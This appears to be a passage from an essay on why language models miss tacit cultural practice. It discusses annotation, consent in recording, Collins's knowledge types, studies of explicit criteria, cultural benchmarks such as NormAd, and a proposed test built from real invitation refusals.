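The same thing happens on a larger scale when researchers prepare recordings for a computer. To make a thousand hours of video searchable, somebody has to attach labels such as "greeting", "refusal" or "polite". The labels come from a list based on people's explicit ideas about what matters in a conversation. If the list has no label for a host glancing at the clock to end a visit, the glance remains in the video but isn't counted. Chakraborty and colleagues report that dataset builders now also use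 language models to caption images and label videos. A model trained mostly on text would presumably describe what writers usually describe, so its captions would have much the same gaps as the web.

Labels also leave some knowledge unstated. The label "rude" doesn't explain what counts as rude in a particular place, so it is useful only to someone who already knows. If annotators from the community apply the label, the data includes their judgment but not an explanation of it. This is a good reason to employ such annotators, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* argues that their participation changes what researchers can validly claim to have measured.

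Developers can avoid some of this by training a model on unlabeled sound and video to predict what comes next in a conversation, much as a language model predicts the next word. Such a model could learn the usual length of a pause without anyone mentioning pauses. But people would again have to rate or describe its behavior to find out whether it has learned the right thing about politeness.

A practical compromise is to play a recording back to the people in it and ask about a particular moment. They may invent a reason for what they did, but the researcher can compare it with the recording.

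### Consent and self-consciousness

Video reveals much more about a person than a rating of flirting on a bus does, because it shows their face, voice and home, and perhaps a quarrel. Researchers can remove names from a transcript fairly easily, but disguising voices and blurring faces damages the intonation and gaze they wanted to record. Everyone in a conversation also has a stake in the recording, including a relative who walks in halfway through. For Lupe and Patricia, a clip that identified them could have had consequences far more serious than embarrassment.

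Consent is harder still when the recording may train an AI system. People can understand why a linguist wants to study how they take turns speaking at dinner, but they would know much less about what they were agreeing to if a company wanted to train a model on the same recording, because nobody can list the model's later uses. They may also be unable to withdraw, since deleting the file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

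Asking for consent also changes the behavior. Labov called this the observer's paradox, because linguists want to know how people speak when nobody is observing them but can find out only by observing. In the New York department stores, Labov avoided the problem by posing as a customer. The sales staff didn't know they were taking part in research, so they spoke naturally but hadn't consented. Labov wrote down only a few sounds from each of them, which is much less intrusive than hiding a camera in a family's kitchen.

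People get used to a camera, and they probably behave more naturally by the second week of recording than in the first hour. But families who agree to have a camera in the kitchen may differ from those who refuse, so a collection could contain a great deal of natural behavior from an unusual set of households.

### Balancing a bicycle and riding it in traffic

Even a perfect recording would not supply every kind of tacit knowledge. Collins classes staying upright on a bicycle as somatic knowledge and riding it through traffic as collective knowledge. The cyclist has to know whether a driver who slows down is giving way or looking for a parking space, and the signs differ from one city to another.

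| | Somatic knowledge | Collective knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Gives instructions but leaves out the feel | Preserves past judgments and some of their reasons |
| Recordings | Show movement, but not force or balance without extra sensors | Show many cases in their settings, up to the day the recording ends |
| Machines | Can in principle do the task, perhaps by a different method | Would have to take part in the life of the group, on Collins's view |

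Somatic knowledge is hard to capture mainly because it depends on the body and is difficult to measure. A video of someone kneading dough doesn't record how hard their hands press, but a sensor could, and a machine does not need human muscles to make bread.

Collective knowledge is hard to record because the group keeps changing what counts as right. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished actions that people can do the same way each time, which machines can take over, from "polimorphic" actions, whose correct form depends on the social situation. Their example of a polimorphic action is writing a love letter. Anyone who records a successful letter and sends the same words to someone else has missed the point. Turning down an invitation is a milder case, since an excuse that worked once may be insulting the third time.

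If that is right, a collection of recordings is always a little out of date, and someone who learns only from it lacks the correction that a member of the group gets from other people's reactions. Research on food-safety inspectors, which Spangher and colleagues cite, illustrates such correction. Inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

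Yet Spangher and colleagues point out that making sense of an ordinary, underspecified request takes some collective knowledge, and that language models have evidently acquired this much. If Turner is right that such knowledge exists only in individuals, models may face no special barrier to acquiring it and might need only enough examples of what individuals do. Collins could reply that the models' knowledge is borrowed from people who did take part. Regular retraining on new conversations would keep that knowledge more current, though the two sides would probably disagree about whether retraining amounts to taking part.

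### Learning from choices people have already made

Spangher and colleagues relied on votes, prizes and rejections because these allow judgment to be studied without an interview or a camera. People who know a researcher is watching tend to fall back on preferences they can explain, whereas an editor who rejects a story is simply doing a job. Newcomers learn in a similar way. A young academic finds out what a field values partly by seeing which papers win prizes.

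One of the two kinds of model limited to explicit criteria could use only checks that a program can run, such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The other could also use written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. For stories, these included whether the rhythm works when someone reads the text aloud. The full model also learned from the texts and verdicts themselves, so it could pick up patterns that no criterion described.

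Spangher and colleagues scored the models by the chance that they would rank a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In predicting readers' votes on short stories, the model with written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured this share of what the full model could predict:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

The share varied between tasks, even within one field.

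| What the models had to predict | Share that stated criteria captured |
|---|---|
| Editors' "best of" lists of stories | All of it |
| Readers' votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Readers' votes on stories | 57% |

Humor surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The choices of small expert panels were generally easier to capture than crowd votes. Across 28 tasks, the number of people behind each decision correlated at 0.46 with the size of the gap. Collins's account of collective knowledge would predict this, but an editor who has to defend a shortlist to colleagues may also simply prefer stories whose merits are easy to defend.

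The obvious suspicion is that the researchers did not look hard enough for criteria. To estimate the value of those they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals they have not caught. If the last round of searching improved the score by *G*, and a share *μ* of the criteria proposed in that round were new, the rest should be worth at most about:

*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

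If the gain is 0.01 and one proposal in five is new, for example, the missing criteria would add about 0.0025. This estimate assumes that searches find the important criteria first. It could be too low if everybody overlooked a single powerful criterion, but the researchers' tests of earlier rounds gave no sign of one.

The full model might also have been using irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. The researchers estimate that removing the ones they could find would lower its score on the story votes to about 0.73, which would roughly halve the gap on this task.

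Two people then read texts that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. Many were clearly written, had a twist or did something new. The readers could name these qualities but often had trouble describing them further. This suggests that some of the gap consists of qualities people notice but cannot define.

The boundary between stated and unstated knowledge is also less clear than it looks in the numbers. One of the best criteria for jokes was whether a joke would spread widely. A language model can apply that criterion only because it already knows a good deal about what people find funny, so the results for stated criteria partly depended on unstated knowledge. The true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one.

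The gap affects which texts the models pick. The full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria when the two disagreed over which paper in a group would be highly cited, but only 1.4 times as often when they disagreed over which answer to a mathematics question was accepted.

Applied to culture, the method would mean collecting people's choices without their reasons. A developer could record which of two polite refusals Persian speakers send, and train a model on thousands of such decisions without asking anyone to explain *taarof*. Spangher and colleagues also recommend recording how people do their work, and leaving to humans the tasks that models cannot learn in any of these ways. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for everyday customs, partly because customs such as taking off one's shoes at the door rarely leave a record of both the option someone chose and the one they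 rejected.

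## Whether the gap matters in use and whether benchmarks can show it

A shopping assistant that must not buy pork for a Muslim customer needs dietary rules, which people have written down at length. It can work without information about how the customer's family passes dishes at dinner. Many products are like this, so developers may be able to ignore much of what cultural datasets leave out.

### Designing for one product and its users

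Zhou and colleagues exposed the gap, but they make a version of this case themselves when they recommend localizing particular products. Software companies did this for foreign markets long before machine translation worked well, by translating only the text their programs needed.

Naming the task limits the knowledge a system needs, and naming the users makes the developer state whom the product is for. A website offered in "Spanish" rarely lets visitors choose a regional variety, so someone has chosen for them, and Zhou and colleagues would prefer that choice to be made openly. Nationality may not be the most useful way to distinguish users. For a health chatbot, they suggest, it could be more useful to distinguish them by how much they understand about medicine.

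The developer also has to decide how the system should treat those users. A recipe app can suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. A health chatbot that infers a patient's beliefs from their nationality may stereotype the patient, so it might do better to ask.

Some human habits would not suit a machine even if it had mastered them. Zhou and colleagues describe an AI-generated podcast in which a host mentions old films "your grandma might watch". A human host would build rapport with this remark by drawing on personal experience, but an AI host has no such experience. Zhou and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may want technology to understand their dialect without speaking it back to them.

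Localization works well as long as somebody can list the requirements. Suppose a company builds an assistant for a country where people normally turn down an offer once before accepting it. The designers grew up elsewhere, so their assistant drops the subject after one refusal. Users find it slightly cold, but they don't think of the first refusal as a rule, so in the feedback survey they ask for a friendlier tone. The designers add exclamation marks, and the assistant still drops the subject after one refusal.

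Hiring local designers would help, though they might sense that something was wrong without being able to express it as a written requirement. A written requirement can also leave too much unspecified. Spangher and colleagues, following Wittgenstein, point out that whether someone has obeyed the substance of a rule depends on how the community interprets it, and "be polite" is such a rule.

Testing the product with local users is probably the best remedy, since people often comment when something breaks a norm they could not have stated. But this testing catches only the failures that annoy users enough that they mention them.

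### Building a system that notices the difference

In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) think that supplying knowledge one culture at a time will never be enough. Any combination of traits such as region, age, religion and occupation can have its own customs, and those customs keep changing. They want systems that can notice an unfamiliar culture and learn about it during the conversation.

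Their argument extends a well-known thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people sending messages. In the new version, several pairs of friends use the cable, and each pair has its own way of talking. The octopus learns them all. Then another shipwreck strands a new pair, and one of them asks to speak to the other. The octopus has four options:

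1. It can refuse to answer, which denies the newcomers a service that everyone else gets.
2. It can answer in the style it already knows, which soon stops making sense to them.
3. It can alternate between listening and answering on a fixed schedule, but newcomers may not arrive on schedule.
4. It can notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going, and learn the new style quickly.

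Saha and colleagues compare the third option to current practice, in which developers train models further on curated cultural data. They recommend the fourth option, which requires two abilities. The first, "variational awareness", is a reasonable sense of how much a practice varies. The second, "explication and negotiation", is the ability to make clear what the system does not know about the user's culture and find it out efficiently.

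Variational awareness can be measured in part by a model's uncertainty. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left. If a question about driving does not name a country, a model that reflects these proportions should have an uncertainty of:

−(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

Once the question names Kenya, where people drive on the left, the model's uncertainty should fall to almost zero. A model can be variationally aware without knowing the right answer for every country, so Saha and colleagues check only whether its uncertainty falls when the question names a place.

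They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with 25 questions about everyday matters in five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for 48 percent of the questions about India and the United States, 40 percent of those about China and Kenya, and only 24 percent of those about Iran. The test was small, and they call the measurements noisy. But Eriksson and colleagues found that later, much stronger models still underestimate how much everyday norms vary between societies.

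The proposal works poorly for the country where people refuse once before accepting, because the assistant has no reason to think that a plain "no, thank you" means anything unusual. If it asked the user to explain, the user might sincerely reply that no means no. Users may also hide the difference by adapting. Saha and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems push people from underrepresented cultures toward the communication styles of better represented ones, and a user who has learned to accept the assistant's first offer no longer shows it the custom of refusing first.

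Saha and colleagues allow for "implicit gathering", in which a system learns from what users do without asking them questions. An assistant that sometimes repeated its offer could discover that many people accept the second time. This seems the most promising way to learn practices that nobody can specify, although the system would need some reason to experiment with repeating offers. Saha and colleagues list how to model users' experiential knowledge among their open questions.

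### What most benchmarks measure

Developers need a way to see the gap before they can decide whether it matters for their product. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks, and most of the prominent ones test factual knowledge or preferences. Others test dynamics (how people create meaning in a particular interaction) or bias (whether a model's output repeats stereotypes).

The researchers also marked each benchmark for six design faults. Their table has 21 names, one more than the text promises.

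| Design fault | Benchmarks marked (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Data from platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| A few annotators represent a whole group | 16 |
| Moral judgment reduced to survey answers | 7 |
| Countries treated as cultures | 6 |
| The majority's answer treated as everyone's | 6 |
| Questions stripped of their context | 4 |

Fixing all six problems might still leave out practices that people don't discuss. A benchmark could have excellent annotators from many communities, record their disagreements, and still contain only customs that somebody thought to mention.

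Such a test misses the same practices that the model does. Suppose that travelers often write that people in Japan do not tip. A dataset builder turns these posts into a question, and a developer trains a model on the same posts or similar ones, so the model answers correctly. But nobody has written about how customers in some town catch a waiter's eye, so the model has not learned it and the test has no question about it.

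Some invented numbers show how misleading the score could be. Say that 60 percent of the situations a system meets depend on customs people discuss and 40 percent on customs they don't. The system handles 90 percent of the first kind correctly and 30 percent of the second. Its overall success rate is:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%

The model would score 90 percent on a benchmark built from statements. If developers then trained it on more statements, its score could rise to 99 percent while its overall success rate rose only to about 71 percent.

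Something like this happened when Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, gave a small version of Gemini access to web search. Its scores improved on BLEnD and on NormAd, the test of etiquette. On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3 to 74.2 percent. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search and "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club, with it.

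Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had the model write stories set in ten countries, with and without search. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, and on average the ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it.

The stories are only moderately good evidence for that conclusion. With search, the model sometimes summarized what a story might contain instead of telling one, and the raters marked it down. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* found the opposite, that adding explicit chains of cultural knowledge improved people's ratings of stories. Explicit knowledge can evidently help with open-ended writing in some setups, but a higher benchmark score does not guarantee better writing.

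### A test of etiquette

*NormAd* comes closer to ordinary life than a quiz does. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,633 short stories about manners in 75 countries and asked models whether a character's behavior was acceptable. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the dataset, a guest in Egypt should leave a little food.

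The stories don't say where they take place. Rao and colleagues gave models that context separately, at one of three levels of detail: the country alone, the country with a general value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the rule itself. A model could answer yes, no or neutral, with neutral meant for stories to which the supplied norm did not apply.

| What came with the story | Best models | People |
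|---|---|---|
| The rule | 82–88% | 95.6% |
| The country and a general value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The country | 51–56% | Not tested |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better. The human scores also come from very few people. Two Indian graduate students judged the stories that came with a rule, and three students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country.

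The first row best separates the explanations, because a model given the rule cannot fail for lack of it. Five of the better models still averaged only 42 percent on the neutral stories, where people scored 98 percent. The models tended to approve of whatever the character did. This tendency probably also caused some of the errors in the other rows, so not all of them come from missing knowledge.

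The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website whose staff interview members of communities around the world and have experts and religious leaders check the results. GPT-4 then turned the norms into stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues mark NormAd as relying on skewed online platforms, which seems a little unfair given the interviews. But each story began as a rule that somebody could explain to an outsider, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas covers only the dominant culture of each country. A perfect score on NormAd would show that a model can apply such rules, but not whether it knows manners that never came up in the interviews.

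### Knowing a convention without using it

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compares the information models contain with the answers they give by default. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is. It answered "green" when the question was about pumpkins in Japan.

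They call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. To measure it, they wrote questions with one American answer and one local answer, such as which of two names is more likely "here". The explicit version was in English and began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". The implicit version was in Turkish and did not mention a place. The gap is the explicit score minus the implicit score.

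The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points across seven models and questions for Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. The largest gap was 68 points, when Aya, a small multilingual model, was tested in Bengali. Larger models generally had smaller gaps. Llama 3.1's gap averaged 37 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 20 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

The two versions are in different languages, so the gap includes any difficulty the model has with the local language. That difficulty may explain part of Aya's result. It cannot explain all of the gap, because adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly reduced it for every model and language.

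Veselovsky and colleagues also found that a model had knowledge that was missing from its answers. They recorded how the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B changed when a prompt included where the user lived, then added that change while the model answered questions that included no location. On questions about cities, the share of local answers rose from 43 to as much as 80 percent. The model must already have known many of these cities, since the intervention taught it no new facts.

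The researchers had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories. The versions became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt named the place where the user lives. Adjusting the models internally avoided most of this.

Newer models are better at using the language of a question. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did better on questions about a culture when asked in that culture's language. But models still often default to American answers. For *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 11 languages other than English, without naming a country. Half of the responses included the American answer, although it would have been right only 26 percent of the time. Most often, the models added it unnecessarily to a correct local answer.

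In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on taboos such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked about each taboo directly, and also wrote "trap" questions that invite the model to help break the taboo without mentioning that it exists.

In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71 percent of the direct questions correctly but fell into the trap 87 percent of the time. It wrongly objected to only 11 percent of harmless cases, so it had not scored 71 percent just by calling everything taboo. Ignorance could therefore explain at most a modest part of the failures. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades agreed well with those of human judges.

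He et al. say that taboos are rarely stated explicitly, yet they collected taboos by having GPT-4o extract statements from websites. They kept a taboo if an authoritative source or at least two statements described it. A taboo so strong that nobody mentions it would not be among the 2,020 they kept.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* most clearly separates knowing a user's cultural context from using it. In its experiment, small cues suggest which of ten countries a user comes from. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, then show the model a picture and ask for the temperature. In one task the model had to name the user's country, and in the other it had to answer the question in suitable units.

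One cue raised accuracy on the country from almost zero to about 80 percent, and two made it almost perfect. Accuracy on the units began at 30 to 60 percent, because a model can often guess correctly, and rose much more slowly. When the researchers instructed the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models did at least as well on the units as on the country. These models could already infer the country and had information about its units, but had failed to connect the two.

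The same experiment included questions closer to tacit practice, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening" and how many eggs are "a few". The models' answers varied more between countries as the cues accumulated. But the researchers could not tell whether the answers were becoming more accurate, because usage differs between people as well as between cultures, so they had no answer key. Making one would require recording what people in each country call 6 p.m.

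### Why these failures are a different problem

A model may be able to state a convention, act on it, both or neither.

| | Acts on the convention | Does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can state it** | Knows it and uses it | Gives Fahrenheit to a user it recognizes as French |
| **Cannot state it** | Has tacit competence, like a native speaker who has never studied grammar | Lacks the practice altogether |

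In the experiments on pumpkins, taboos and units, models knew a fact but failed to apply it (the top right cell). Zhou and colleagues' argument gives reason to worry about failures where the model never learned the practice (the bottom right cell). A developer can fix many failures of the first kind with a better prompt, and Veselovsky and colleagues fixed such failures by adjusting the model's internal activity. Neither method would help with a practice the model never learned.

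Models can also know more than they report when asked (the bottom left cell). *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares direct measurements of models' grammatical knowledge with what the models can report in a chat. The direct measurements were usually higher, mainly in languages with plenty of training data. A benchmark that asks for the rule would underestimate what these models know.

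Linguists face this problem when they test people's knowledge of grammar. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) points out that asking non-experts to identify a grammatical construction tests whether they have learned the formal concept, and that their tacit knowledge shows only in how they use the construction in natural settings. By the same reasoning, a test of tacit cultural knowledge has to start from something people did.

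### A test that would separate the two

Refusing an invitation would make a good first subject, because people often do it in writing and also give advice about it. Researchers could collect a thousand invitations and replies from private chats in one town, with everyone's consent. They would separately collect what people say about refusing, from advice columns, forums and interviews with the same residents.

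Each test item would describe an invitation and offer four replies. One version would ask which reply people in the town say is right, and the other would ask which reply the recipient sent. Items where the two answers differ are the most informative. If residents say people should always give a reason, but they mostly just write "can't, sorry!" to close friends, a model that has learned only the advice will choose the wrong reply in the second version.

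The researchers would also vary whether an item names the town or only hints at it. They could check the hints as *CCBENCH* does, by requiring that a reader can draw the inference from the conversation alone. The results might look like these invented scores:

| | Town named | Town only hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| What people say | 90% | 70% |
| What people did | 60% | 45% |

The 20-point drop in the top row is a failure to apply knowledge, since the model does well once it has the town's name. The drop from 90 to 60 percent in the first column needs another explanation, because the model had the name in both cases.

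Conduct may simply be harder to predict than advice. To allow for this, residents would take the test as well. If they scored 95 percent on what people say and 85 percent on what people did, the model's remaining shortfall would be:

(90 − 60) − (95 − 85) = 20 points

Good guessing can instead make a model seem to know the town better than it does. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that judged a situation correctly through general social reasoning, without using the cultural norms it had been given. The test should therefore include a version that gives no clue about the place. If the model scored 50 percent on that version, only 10 points of its 60 would come from knowing the town. It would also be useful to compare the model with outsiders who had read the same advice columns, to see whether it knows the town any better than they do.

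People in the town will not all behave alike, so for some items the researchers should compare proportions. Suppose that 60 percent of residents apologize, 30 percent give an excuse and 10 percent just say no, while the model predicts 95, 5 and 0 percent. Half the sum of the differences measures the mismatch:

(35 + 25 + 10) / 2 = 35 points

A model can get the most common reply right and still do badly on this measure, which would show that it stereotypes people by exaggerating how common that reply is.

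All of this works only for conduct that people discuss at least a little, because otherwise there would be no advice to compare it with. To learn about undiscussed practice, researchers could repeat the test for many customs and count how often each one comes up in a model's training text. The experiment on units included a simple version of this count, a search of large web collections for currency names, in which "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies combined. Counting remarks about a custom would be harder, but it is feasible because developers of some open models publish their training data.

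If, among equally common customs, models predicted conduct worse for those that people discuss less, that would be good evidence that the gap in explicit talk carries over to the models. If the amount of discussion made no difference, the view that ordinary text supplies the missing practice would look much stronger. Eriksson and colleagues found that models did best on vulgar behavior, but they could only speculate about the role of discussion because nobody had counted how often people discuss each behavior.

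The test should ask models to predict what people did, without assuming that the models should behave the same way. A company may have good reasons for its chatbot to give a full apology where the residents would write two words. A text-only test would miss pauses and gestures.

A benchmark built from real refusals would need fresh material fairly often. Once researchers publish a thousand refusals with the right answers, the next generation of models may train on them.
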